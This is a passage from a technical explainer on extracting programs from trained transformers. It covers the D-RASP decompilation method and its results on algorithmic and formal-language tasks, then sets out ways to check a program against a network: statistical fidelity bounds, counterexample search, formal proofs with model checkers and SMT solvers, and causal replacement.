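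Testing methods is a good but limited reason to build these constrained networks. A method that fails on one is unlikely to succeed on an ordinary network. But because the constraints remove superposition, success would reveal little about how well the method handles it.

The constraints can also change which algorithm a network learns. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to find the larger of the last two numbers, it usually used arithmetic, adding the difference to the previous number if the current one was larger. When they removed the arithmetic modules, an attention head learned to pick out the larger number directly. To simulate a spring, the network normally computed each position from the previous two. When they hid those two positions, it found an equivalent formula that uses the position three steps back. Because the algorithm changed while the task stayed the same, a program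 from a constrained network is weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer performs that task. Researchers who want to know that have to start from the ordinary transformer's own weights.

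## Decompiling ordinarily trained transformers

An ordinary transformer's residual stream does not store variables in separate places. Huang and colleagues recover the variables by tracking where each contribution to the stream came from. Their method rewrites a trained transformer's weights as a program in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), then removes as much of the program as it can without changing the outputs much.

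In earlier work, Baker (2023), Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) and Langosco and colleagues (2024) tried to recover RASP programs from weights produced by the compiler Tracr rather than by training. Tracr arranges the weights to mirror a program, so success on its output is weak evidence that a method would work on trained networks.

Huang and colleagues trained each of their transformers in the standard way on a single task. The networks follow GPT-2's design but are much smaller, with at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 dimensions in the residual stream.

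### The language

A D-RASP program starts with two variables. One, `token`, holds the symbol at each position, and the other, `pos`, holds the position number. Both are lists of zeros with a single 1. With the alphabet a, b, c, for example, the symbol b is (0, 1, 0). The program builds on these with four operations:

- Select gives a score to every pair of positions. If $q$ and $k$ are variables and $A$ is a matrix, the score that position $i$ gives to position $s$ is $\alpha(i,s) = q(i)^\top A\,k(s)$. A simpler version uses only $k$.
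- Aggregate adds up one or more sets of scores and converts them into weights with the softmax formula, $w(i,s) = e^{\alpha(i,s)} / \sum_{s' \le i} e^{\alpha(i,s')}$. It then uses the weights to average a variable over the current and earlier positions.
- An element-wise operation applies a function to the variables at a single position. The function can be anything, including a small neural network.
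- Project multiplies a variable by a matrix to give each possible next symbol a score. The program adds up these scores to make its prediction.

When $q$ and $k$ are both `token`, each list contains a single 1, so the score is one entry of $A$. $A$ is then a table of how strongly each symbol attends to every other symbol.

D-RASP differs from RASP and C-RASP mainly in using softmax, which allows it to reproduce a real attention head exactly. But Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs that round their intermediate values, use only certain parameter values, and don't use `pos` compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs.

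### From one attention head to four selectors

At the input, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E\,t_i + P\,p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos`, and $E$ and $P$ are the network's embedding matrices. An attention head with matrices $Q$ and $K$ gives position $s$ the score

$$(E\,t_i + P\,p_i)^\top\, Q^\top K\, (E\,t_s + P\,p_s)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

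$$t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s \;+\; t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_s \;+\; p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s \;+\; p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_s$$

Each term is a selector, and the matrix in its brackets comes directly from the weights. The first compares symbols with symbols, the last compares positions with positions, and the other two compare symbols with positions. For an alphabet of 26 letters, the first matrix has 26 rows and 26 columns, whether the residual stream holds 16 numbers or 256. A reader can therefore look up how strongly "a" attends to "b" without interpreting the numbers in the stream. This avoids the problem of overlapping features, at least when the features are symbols or positions.

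The head then averages what it reads, which D-RASP expresses as two aggregate operations with the same weights, one for `token` and one for `pos`. The feed-forward layer computes a fifth variable from these two averages and the two original variables. Each of the five variables has its own project operation. A transformer with one layer and one head thus becomes a 13-line program with four selects, two aggregates, one element-wise operation, five projects and the final prediction.

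### Why the exact translation is so long

A head in a second layer would read all five variables, so it would need 25 selectors. Each later layer adds more variables, and the number of selectors grows with their square. For networks with four heads per layer, the formula that Huang and colleagues give for the length leads to these figures:

| Layers | Variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
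| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

Each variable represents one path through the network. For example, one variable holds the symbols after a head in the first layer has averaged them and a head in the third has averaged the result. Each of the four heads in a layer adds a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The number then doubles, on the assumption that each variable has a separate feed-forward function.

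### The assumption about layer normalisation

Multiplying out the brackets works only if the head reads the sum directly. In a GPT-2-style transformer, a step called layer normalisation comes first. It subtracts the average $\bar{x}$ from the numbers in the stream and divides by their spread:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta$$

The spread depends on everything in the stream. If the position's contribution changes, so does the scale of the symbol's contribution, and the network's calculation no longer separates into terms. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with multiplication by a constant:

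$$(x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

They learn a separate constant for each component that reads the stream. The exact translation requires this replacement to leave the network's behaviour unchanged, which they call the linear layer norm assumption. They cite a 2025 finding by Baroni and colleagues that language models can be fine-tuned to satisfy it with little loss of performance. The assumption is harder to satisfy here because the network's weights stay fixed.

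### Cutting the program down

The method prunes in stages, without ever writing out all 16 million lines. It first prunes connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines. It then expands what is left into separate paths and prunes those, and finally prunes individual selectors.

Each connection has an adjustable gate. Training sets the gates to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{network} \,\|\, \text{program}) + \lambda \times \text{expected number of connections}$$

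The first term measures how far the program's output probabilities are from the network's. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces whatever the connection carried. The constant is the same for every input and position, so it carries no information about the string. Larger values of $\lambda$ give shorter but less faithful programs. In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues try many values and choose the shortest program that meets their 90% criterion. Their interactive page lets readers compare the longer and shorter versions.

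The next step simplifies the feed-forward layers. A function of several variables is hard to interpret, so the method tries to replace it with a sum of functions of one variable each:

$$f(v_1, \dots, v_n) \approx f_1(v_1) + \dots + f_n(v_n)$$

The new functions are small neural networks trained for this purpose. In the published programs, 88% of the element-wise operations have a single input. The method then compares each function with the entries in a small library. One entry, "harden", puts a 1 at the largest value in a list and 0 everywhere else. If none of the entries fits, a person has to work out what the function does from samples of its inputs and outputs.

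Finally, the method tries to replace each matrix with a named pattern. For example, `k==q` selects positions where two variables are equal, and `k==q-1` selects the previous position. If no pattern fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. This training uses the loss for the original task, so it rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the network, which makes little difference when the network is almost always right. Training stops if agreement falls too far.

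In the published programs, named patterns replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the element-wise operations. Most operations therefore still contain a numerical matrix or a small neural network, so the number of lines is an incomplete measure of how simple a program is. For example, a program for sorting has only five lines, but its first line uses a table with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers.

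### A three-line program

The 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations in the table both come from networks that find the most frequent letter in a string. After pruning, both become the same three lines:

```python
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k), special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it averages `token` evenly over all positions. For the string "obro", with a marker at each end, this gives o a share of 2/6, and b and r 1/6 each. The second line turns each letter's share into its score and leaves out the markers. The third chooses the letter with the highest score, o.

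Decompiling a network trained on strings of two symbols gave essentially the same program, although its residual stream holds 16 numbers instead of 256. Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage over older translations from transformers into logic, which usually need a separate formula for each number in the stream.

### Copying a string without repeated symbols

For this task, the network reads a list such as 14, 23, 6 and a separator, then has to write the list again. Leaving out the treatment of special markers, the extracted program is:

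```python
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

The first two lines store the previous symbol at each position. The next two find the position whose previous symbol equals the current one, and copy the symbol there:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
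|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 | 23 | 6 |
| Previous symbol (a1) | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| Output | | | | | 14 | 23 | 6 | end |

At position 6, the current symbol is 14. The previous symbol stored for position 3 is also 14, so the program outputs the symbol at position 3, which is 23. At position 8, the current symbol is 6. No number followed 6 in the original list, so the program uses a fixed preference for the end marker and outputs that. At the separator, a special rule retrieves the first number.

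Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head, and have found it in language models. Zhou and colleagues had proposed it as the RASP program for this task, so the extraction confirms a prediction about the network's internals. The program also shows why repeated symbols are a problem. In the list 14, 23, 14, 6, both 23 and 6 follow 14, and nothing in the program would favour either.

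Existing methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, usually explain the behaviour only on inputs of one length or template. The number to copy could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit would need connections from every position. The program's select operation covers every position in one line.

### Brackets nested to depth four

In this language, "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one, and at most four brackets can be open at once. At every position, the network has to output all the symbols that could come next. The extracted program again starts by averaging `token` evenly over all positions, which gives the shares of a's, b's and the start marker. An element-wise function then applies three rules:

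- "a" may follow if #a − #b is less than 4 × #start.
- "b" may follow if #a is greater than #b.
- The string may end if #a equals #b.

An average gives only fractions of the string's length, but the depth limit is an absolute number. The start marker solves this problem because it occurs exactly once. Dividing the difference between the shares of a's and b's by the marker's share gives the current depth:

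| String so far | Share of start marker | Share of a | Share of b | Depth | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | a, b |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | b |
| aaaab | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 3 | a, b |
| aabb | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | a, end |

Yang and Chiang's C-RASP program for balanced brackets also checks whether a bracket ever closes before it opens, but the extracted program doesn't. Given "ba", it would find equal shares and allow the string to end. Huang and colleagues trained and tested the network only on valid strings, so their comparison doesn't show whether the network makes the same mistake.

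The three rules are also an interpretation, which Huang and colleagues worked out from sample inputs and outputs. No function in the library matched the element-wise operation, so it remained a neural network. After 150 symbols, the shares for depths 3 and 4 differ by only 1/151, so the operation has to be very precise on long strings.

The programs for depths 2 and 12 are longer, with 9 and 14 lines compared with 4. Both networks give a's and b's unequal weights when averaging, and other parts of the programs compensate. The depth-2 language is the simplest of the three but doesn't have the shortest program, so a program's length depends on the network as well as the task.

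### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested length generalisation on strings of up to 150. They count a decompilation as successful if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of inputs, at every position that carried a training signal. The table counts a network as generalising if it was right on at least 90% of inputs of 101 to 150 symbols:

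| Kind of task | Best network generalised | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures are addition, parity and copying with repeated symbols.

Comparisons between networks trained on the same task are more informative, because the task can't explain the difference. Three networks learned to reverse lists perfectly at the training lengths. Two were also right on more than 99% of lists of 101 to 150 symbols, and the method decompiled both. The third got none of those longer lists right, and the method failed on it. Across all the algorithmic tasks, the main results cover 31 networks, including 11 saved partway through training. The method succeeded on all 13 that generalised and on none of the other 18.

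The nine successes on formal languages include some very easy cases, and three of the programs use no attention. One always gives the same output, because its language consists only of strings of 1s, so another 1 or the end of the string can always follow. The other two look up the current symbol in a table of what may come next.

### Do networks that generalise contain simple programs?

Huang and colleagues describe their results as the most direct evidence so far that transformers implement simple RASP programs. This supports the length-generalisation conjecture. They conclude in the paper that generalising networks "often" implement such programs, but in their lay summary they claim this only for "some Transformers".

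The five failures on formal languages are the most direct evidence against a stronger claim. All five networks were right on every long test string, but replacing layer normalisation with constants changed their behaviour too much. One had learned a version of flip-flop, the language that models a one-bit memory. C-RASP can't express this language, so theory predicts the failure. Huang and colleagues suggest the network scored well because their test strings were not designed to be difficult.

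The other four languages do have short programs. One allows brackets nested to depth 3, and the method succeeded on the versions with depths 2, 4 and 12. The network for depth 3 may perform a similar calculation in a way that depends on layer normalisation, or it may have learned a more complicated solution. The method can't distinguish these cases. When Huang and colleagues kept the original layer normalisation and only pruned connections, most of the networks on which the method had failed still needed many connections. This suggests that some networks generalise without a simple program inside.

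Huang and colleagues reply that the assumption usually holds for networks that generalise, so it should rarely cause the method to miss a short program. This fits the algorithmic tasks well, but on the formal languages the assumption failed for five of the 14 networks that generalised. Huang and colleagues also point out, correctly, that whenever the method succeeds, the program matches the original network with its layer normalisation intact.

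They describe the method's failures on networks that do not generalise as a scientific insight rather than a weakness, because such networks probably contain no short program. But the test itself makes success unlikely for these networks. On most tasks, training inputs have lengths up to 50 and test inputs are spread evenly over lengths up to 150, so about two-thirds of test inputs are longer than any in training. If a network is right up to length 50 and wrong on everything longer, a correct program can match it on only about a third of test inputs. A program could match it on 90% only by reproducing its errors, which may have no simple pattern.

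Huang and colleagues tested this explanation on six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but did badly on longer inputs. When they compared outputs only up to length 50, three of the six passed the layer-normalisation step. The other three still failed, with almost no agreement. So some networks that fail to generalise may follow a simple rule within the training lengths, while others seem to use a complicated method even at lengths where they are accurate. A program that matched a network only up to length 50 wouldn't explain why the network fails on longer inputs.

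### The choice of networks

For each task, Huang and colleagues trained networks with every combination of five settings, 108 combinations in all, and chose the one that generalised best. This is a sensible way to find out whether a network can contain a simple program, but it doesn't show how common such networks are. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which the best network generalised, they also trained ten networks with one fixed set of settings and different random seeds:

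| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of neighbours | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated symbol | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

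Generalisation and successful decompilation are still correlated, but less closely than in the main results. The method failed on at least three networks that generalised and succeeded on at least three that didn't. Some of these exceptions may be near misses, since both measures have a cut-off at 90%. The counting program describes a network that only one of the ten seeds produced.

Different seeds often led to different programs, though Huang and colleagues consider these programs similar in practice. On four tasks, there were fewer distinct programs than distinct pruned networks, which can happen because a program doesn't record which head or layer performs an operation. Varying the pruning penalty on a single network had less effect. For 10 of 21 networks, every run that met the 90% criterion gave the same program.

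### What the 90% criterion allows

The criterion is stricter on some tasks than on others. If a task has 100 trained positions and errors at different positions are independent, the program has to agree with the network at about 99.9% of positions to match it on 90% of inputs. On the most-frequent-bit task, only one position counts, so a program that always answered 1 would match about half the time.

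Two of the published programs also fall below the criterion in their final form. Both met it after pruning, but replacing their matrices and functions reduced agreement from 92% to 80% for the program that handles three interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for the one that counts. Replacements are evaluated relative to the pruned program's score, so a result below 90% can be accepted. For each task, a program from a second network stayed above 90%. These losses are exceptions, since agreement averaged 95% across all the networks after the final step.

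### What the programs establish about mechanism

These programs are stronger evidence about mechanism than programs fitted to outputs, because each starts as an exact translation of the weights, given the assumption about layer normalisation. But Huang and colleagues claim to have found only a "sufficient" part of that translation. In the four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter, a single averaging operation is enough to reproduce the answers. Other heads may compute the same average as a backup or do nothing useful, and we can't tell which from the three-line program. The retrained feed-forward functions also imitate parts of the network rather than copy them.

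A network can also change its method after it has learned the task. Huang and colleagues extracted programs from two stages of training a network to copy lists with no repeated pair of neighbours. Such a network has to match two consecutive symbols to find its place in the list. After 3,300 steps, it used one selector for each symbol and added their scores, so the position where both matched had the highest total. Later in training, a feed-forward layer combined three neighbouring symbols into one variable, with an entry for every possible triple. The change could not be detected from accuracy, which was above 99% on long lists at both stages.

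The method has not been applied to language models. In their presentation, Huang and colleagues say that a short RASP program probably can't describe a whole language model but might describe part of one. Induction heads make this plausible, since the copying program has the same structure. To test this, researchers would first have to separate such a part from everything else the model has learned.

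## Checking the program against the network

Huang and colleagues' 90% criterion, like most of the fidelity figures reported so far, is based on a sample of inputs. A sample can show that a program and a network rarely disagree on inputs of one kind, but only a proof can show that they never disagree. Researchers have to intervene in a particular part of the network to learn anything about it.

### Agreement on held-out inputs

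Suppose a program and a network give the same output on $n$ random inputs that the search for the program did not use. If they really disagree on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing $n$ matches in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual upper limit on $p$, at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When there are some mismatches, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives a range for the true fidelity:

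| Test inputs | Upper limit on disagreement if all match | Range for fidelity if 87% match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 79.0% to 92.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 84.8% to 88.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 86.3% to 87.6% |
| 65,536 | 0.005% | 86.7% to 87.3% |

The first row applies to the house-buying rule that Tey and Jiang recovered from Gemini, which matched the model's decisions on 87 of 100 test houses. The last row uses the size of the test batches that Michaud and colleagues used for MIPS, although those batches compared the networks with the correct answers, not with the programs. Even with a limit of 0.005%, a network that passes one such batch could still be wrong on about 48 of the roughly one million pairs of ten-bit numbers.

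These limits assume that the test inputs were not used to choose the program. If a search tries 1,000 candidates on the same 100 inputs and keeps one that matches on all of them, the limit rises from 3% to about 9%, because with more candidates it is more likely that a poor program will match by chance. Testing the chosen program on new inputs avoids this problem.

The interval also doesn't show whether a score is good. If a network rejects 95% of strings, a program that always rejects has a fidelity of 95%. Another program with a fidelity of 97% has found something, but it removes only two-fifths of the mismatches that the constant program leaves. A simple correction makes this visible:

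$$\frac{\text{fidelity} - \text{fidelity of the best constant program}}{1 - \text{fidelity of the best constant program}}$$

Here the corrected score is 0.02/0.05, or 40%. Another option is to report agreement separately for the strings the network accepts and those it rejects. The constant program then scores 0% on one group and 100% on the other.

The right baseline depends on the kind of output. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs for attention heads with three baselines: even attention, attention to a random word in each row, and attention to one random word throughout. Many GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the first word, so a program that always puts all the weight on that word would have been a harder baseline.

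Like any fidelity figure, these limits hold only for the distribution that the test inputs came from. If a program and a network agree on 10,000 random strings of up to 50 symbols, they probably disagree on less than 0.03% of such strings. On strings of 100 symbols they might disagree every time, and testing more short strings would not reveal this. Some explanation methods deliberately work within a very narrow distribution. LIME, for example, makes small changes to one input and fits a linear approximation to the network's outputs nearby. *SymTorch* (2026) presents a framework for replacing neural computations with formulas. It includes a variant of LIME, proposed by Fong and Motani in 2025, that fits a formula instead of a linear approximation and adds points from the real data to the altered copies. A formula that matches the network near one input may still be wrong for inputs further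 away.

### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests can also miss important inputs, even when they are drawn from the right distribution. The hardest case for a ten-bit adder is a carry that starts at the lowest bit and passes through the other nine. Only 1 random pair in 2,048 has this form, so a set of 100 random tests has about a 95% chance of including none. A person can easily write such a test by hand, for example 1,023 + 1.

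A tester can therefore choose inputs that seem likely to expose a difference, some of them by reading the program. If the program has a threshold, the tester can try a pair of inputs on either side of it, like the pairs of houses suggested earlier for the rule recovered from Gemini. If the network's answer does not change, the program's threshold is in the wrong place or the network has none. For a program that counts, the tester can try ties and counts that differ by one, and for a loop, the empty input and the longest one allowed. These tests can miss a point where the network changes its behaviour but the program has no threshold, because a tester could not find that point by reading the program.

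Longer inputs can expose small errors that build up in a network. Suppose a recurrent network keeps a running total but adds an extra 0.004 at every step, and outputs the total rounded to the nearest whole number. It gives the right answer for the first 124 steps and starts to fail at about step 125, so no test on lists of 100 numbers would reveal the problem. A better approach is to keep doubling the length until the program and the network disagree, and then to report that length along with the fidelity.

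Rival programs are a third source of tests. If two programs fit all the recorded outputs, running the network on any input where they differ will rule out at least one of them. The obvious rival is the correct rule for the task. In the example at the start, programs A (the correct rule) and B (which reproduces most of the network's errors) differ on only 40 of 1,000 inputs. Only those 40 can give evidence for preferring B, and a random test picks one of them just 1 time in 25. Chan and Cotterell use disagreement between candidates to choose queries during a search, and the same idea works for checking a finished program.

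A single counterexample proves that the program and the network differ, but not that they differ often. If a tester picks 100 difficult inputs and finds 50 mismatches, the program's fidelity on ordinary inputs could still be 99.9%. The fidelity estimate should therefore exclude the difficult inputs and use a new random sample after any repair to the program. A search that finds no counterexample does not justify an upper limit like those in the table, because its inputs are not a random sample.

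Testing can prove that the program matches the network only if it covers every input. There are 2,097,150 strings of one to 20 symbols over a two-letter alphabet, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. If the program gives the same output as the network on every string, this proves that they match for strings of up to 20 symbols. Running the network on every string soon becomes impractical as the limit rises, since there are about 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 symbols.

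### Proving a property of the program

A program has an exact meaning, so it is possible to prove statements about what it does on infinitely many inputs. Jiang and colleagues do this for C-RASP by translating programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems. Every variable in Lustre is an endless stream of values. The operator `pre` gives a variable's previous value, and an arrow supplies the first value, so `X = 1 -> pre(X) + 1` defines the stream 1, 2, 3 and so on. With the variable names used earlier and slightly condensed, the bracket program becomes:

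```
Open       = (0 -> pre(Open)) + (if I = 0 then 1 else 0);
Close      = (0 -> pre(Close)) + (if I = 1 then 1 else 0);
V          = Open < Close;
Violations = (0 -> pre(Violations)) + (if V then 1 else 0);
D          = (Violations = 0) and (Open = Close);
```

`I` is the input, with 0 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one. In C-RASP, a count covers all earlier positions. The translation turns the count into a running total, so each step depends only on the step before.

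This form suits Kind 2, a model checker for Lustre. A model checker can prove a property for every length by induction, showing that it holds at the first step and that each later step preserves it. Kind 2 passes the resulting formulas to SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which look for values that make a formula about numbers and truth values true, or show that none exist.

To compare two C-RASP programs, Jiang and colleagues run both on the same stream. Because streams are infinite, they follow each string with an end marker and a filler symbol that repeats forever. Kind 2 then tries to prove that if the first program has accepted the string when the end marker arrives, the second has too. A proof in both directions shows that the programs accept the same strings. If the property fails, Kind 2 returns a stream that violates it, which Jiang and colleagues convert back into a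 string. A shorter bracket program that checked only whether the final counts were equal would fail because it would accept strings such as $]\,[$.

A proof in one direction is also useful, because the second program can describe a property rather than a whole task. If it accepts exactly the strings with at least as many opening as closing brackets, a successful check proves that the first program never accepts a string with more closing than opening brackets. Jiang and colleagues used this check in a search where the user supplies labelled examples and a partial specification. Each string that violates the specification becomes a new negative example. The search succeeded on 11 of 18 languages within 300 seconds.

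Their search for shorter equivalent programs, which succeeded on 15 of the 18, gives an idea of the cost:

| Language | Rounds of search and checking | Search (seconds) | Model checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| Balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 | 41.7 |
| Equal blocks of a's, b's and c's | 22 | 88.7 | 42.4 |
| Brackets nested at most 2 deep | 27 | 63.9 | 90.8 |
| Brackets nested at most 3 deep | 12 | not solved | not solved |

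For brackets nested at most 3 deep, the search completed 12 rounds before it ran out of time. In the 15 successful cases, model checking took about 1.7 to 4.3 seconds per round.

Such a method cannot always succeed, because no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they accept the same strings. If two programs differ, trying all strings in order of length will eventually find one on which they disagree. If they are equivalent, that search never ends, and Kind 2 may not find a proof either, so a timeout does not show whether the programs are equivalent. Rules that count within a window of recent positions cause a more practical problem, because the translation needs a separate term for each position in the window.

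Michaud and colleagues checked the binary adder that MIPS recovered with a different tool, Dafny. They rewrote the Python program in Dafny by hand and specified that its output must equal Dafny's built-in addition. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first step and after every step. In their invariant, the carry equals the two input bits from the previous step if those bits were equal, and otherwise it is the opposite of the previous output bit. Dafny checked that each step preserves this invariant and that the finished output meets the specification.

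The proof covers only ten-bit numbers, although Michaud and colleagues write that it covers any binary numbers. Dafny's built-in addition drops a carry out of the tenth bit, as the program does, so 0 counts as the correct answer to 1,023 + 1. The invariant does not depend on the numbers having ten bits, so a proof for every length looks feasible, but it would need a specification without a fixed width.

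### Proving that the program equals the network

Neither of these proofs involves the network, and proofs that do are much harder. Jiang and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete for neural networks with a fixed number of inputs, so it is possible in principle but can be very slow. Verification is undecidable for transformers that read strings of any length. Researchers therefore restrict the claim to a finite set of inputs, such as all strings up to a certain length.

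If the set of possible inputs is small enough, researchers can run both the program and the network on all of them. The network behind the MIPS adder is so small that a computer could quickly run it on every pair of ten-bit numbers. Full agreement would prove that the program matches the network on those inputs, which the Dafny proof does not show. Michaud and colleagues do not report running this test.

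For larger sets, an SMT solver can reason about many inputs at once. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies this to circuits within transformers. The solver receives an exact description of the circuit $C$, a program $P$ and a finite set of inputs $D$, and looks for a counterexample:

$$\exists x \in D:\; d(C, x) \ne P(x)$$

Here $d$ extracts the answer from the circuit's output. If the solver shows that no such $x$ exists, the program and the circuit give the same answer on every input in $D$.

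A tiny network shows what the solver works with. It reads two bits, $x$ and $y$, and has one hidden unit:

$$h = \max(0,\, x + y - 1), \qquad \text{output} = x + y - 2h$$

The candidate program returns the remainder when $x + y$ is divided by 2. A solver can handle $h = \max(0, x + y - 1)$ as two cases: either $x + y - 1 \le 0$ and $h = 0$, or $x + y - 1 > 0$ and $h = x + y - 1$. It then adds the conditions that $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1 and that the program and network outputs differ. No values satisfy all these conditions, which proves that the program matches the network on $D$, but not on other inputs. If $x$ and $y$ may also be 2, the solver can return $x = 2$, $y = 1$, for which the network outputs −1 and the program outputs 1.

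Each hidden unit of this kind adds a choice between two cases, so 30 units allow about a billion combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of units. Some circuits are also hard to write as a formula a solver can handle. The exponentials in attention weights are one likely obstacle.

For such circuits, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* describes checking the program indirectly, using a surrogate, a simpler model that a solver can encode. One check shows that the surrogate gives the same answer as the circuit on every input in $D$, and another shows that the program matches the surrogate. Together they prove that the program matches the circuit on $D$. But if the first check involves running the circuit on every input, a researcher could record its answers and compare them directly with the program's.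 The surrogate would then mainly be useful for letting a solver test other properties, or many candidate programs, without running the circuit again.

Even the direct proof applies to an idealised circuit that calculates with exact numbers, whereas the software that runs a network rounds its numbers at each step. When two possible answers have almost equal scores, rounding could reverse their order and make the network give an answer that contradicts the proof. Proving that the winning score always leads by more than the largest possible rounding error would rule this out. A program that exactly matches the circuit may also disagree with the whole network if other parts of the network affect the answer.

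### Replacing a component with the program

Causal replacement tests whether a program can stand in for one component of a network. Researchers run the network on a set of inputs, replace the component's output with the program's, let the later layers run on it, and measure how much the final output changes. If it barely changes, the program is an adequate substitute for that component on those inputs.

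That result is only informative if the component matters. Deleting the component provides a comparison, and the share of the damage that the program avoids is a better measure than the damage alone:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the original network | 20 | 20 |
| Perplexity with the head deleted | 30 | 20.4 |
| Perplexity with the program in its place | 22 | 20.3 |
| Share of the damage avoided | 80% | 25% |

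In this invented example, head 2's program raises perplexity much less than head 1's, but the evidence for head 1's program is far better. Deletion can be a misleading comparison, because setting a component's output to zero may give later layers a value they never received in training, which would exaggerate the component's importance. Replacing the output with its average is a milder test, and it plays the same role as the constant program in a fidelity test.

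Hayes and colleagues, who used deletion as one of their comparisons, also found that replacing a head with a program did less damage when the program's attention pattern overlapped more closely with the head's. This supports using the overlap to select programs, since calculating it takes much less computation than measuring the damage. But they measured perplexity on the same collection of stories that they had used to write the programs, so that part of the test covers only the kind of text the programs were based on.

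Perplexity is also closer to a measure of accuracy than of fidelity, because it compares the network's predictions with the actual text. A replacement could improve some predictions and worsen others, leaving perplexity unchanged while the network behaves differently. Comparing the modified network's probabilities with the original's at each word would detect this.

A successful replacement does not show that the component works like the program. A researcher could test this by editing the vectors that a head receives from earlier layers so that one word resembles another. The head's attention might move, but the program's cannot, because it depends only on the text. Replacement experiments on ordinary sentences don't include such edits. They can also miss a component's role when other components do the same job, since those components may compensate for a bad program.

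If the network is trained after the replacement, its other parts can learn to do the program's work. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* prevents this by freezing the parameters outside the program and recording a digital fingerprint of them. Training may change only parameters that have no effect when the program is switched off. With the program off, the network therefore behaves exactly as it did before the training, so any improvement must come through the program.

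### Two programs that always agree

The program that MIPS recovered for adding the last five numbers keeps them in a queue, as shown earlier. At each step it reads a new number `x`:

```python
a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
output = a + b + c + d + e
```

Another program for the same task keeps a running total, adding the new number and subtracting the one that leaves the queue:

```python
total = total + x - e
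a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
output = total
```

All the variables start at 0. If `total` equals the sum of the queue before a step, it still does afterwards, because both lose `e` and gain `x`. The programs therefore give the same output on every list of whole numbers, whatever its length. They are equally faithful to any network, so a researcher cannot use queries or counterexamples to choose between them.

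The two programs respond differently when a researcher alters their memory. If the researcher adds 1 to a number in the first program's queue between two steps, at most the next four outputs are wrong, because the altered number then leaves the queue. If the researcher adds 1 to `total` in the second program, every later output is too high by 1. The researcher could similarly disturb a network's hidden state and see whether the error disappears. If every disturbance fades within four outputs, the network does not keep a running total as the second program does.

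Such experiments cannot distinguish every pair of programs. Before MIPS simplified the weights of its network for this task, it produced the tangled program shown earlier, whose five variables hold mixtures of the five most recent numbers. Apart from constants, one variable is minus the total of those numbers, and another is the sum of the second and fifth most recent. The queue can be calculated from these mixtures and the mixtures from the queue, so for any disturbance to one program's memory, there is a disturbance to the other's that has the same effect on later outputs. Both programs came from the same network, and neither the outputs nor these disturbances give a reason to say that it uses the queue rather than the mixtures.

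## The tasks used as tests

Researchers typically test these methods on tasks such as adding the last five numbers in a list. This task has a short rule and one right answer for every input, and it can be done without a neural network. The tasks fall into a few families, which differ mainly in what the network has to store.

### Lists of numbers

Michaud and colleagues wrote the 62 tasks for MIPS by hand. Each task turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list, with one output per step.

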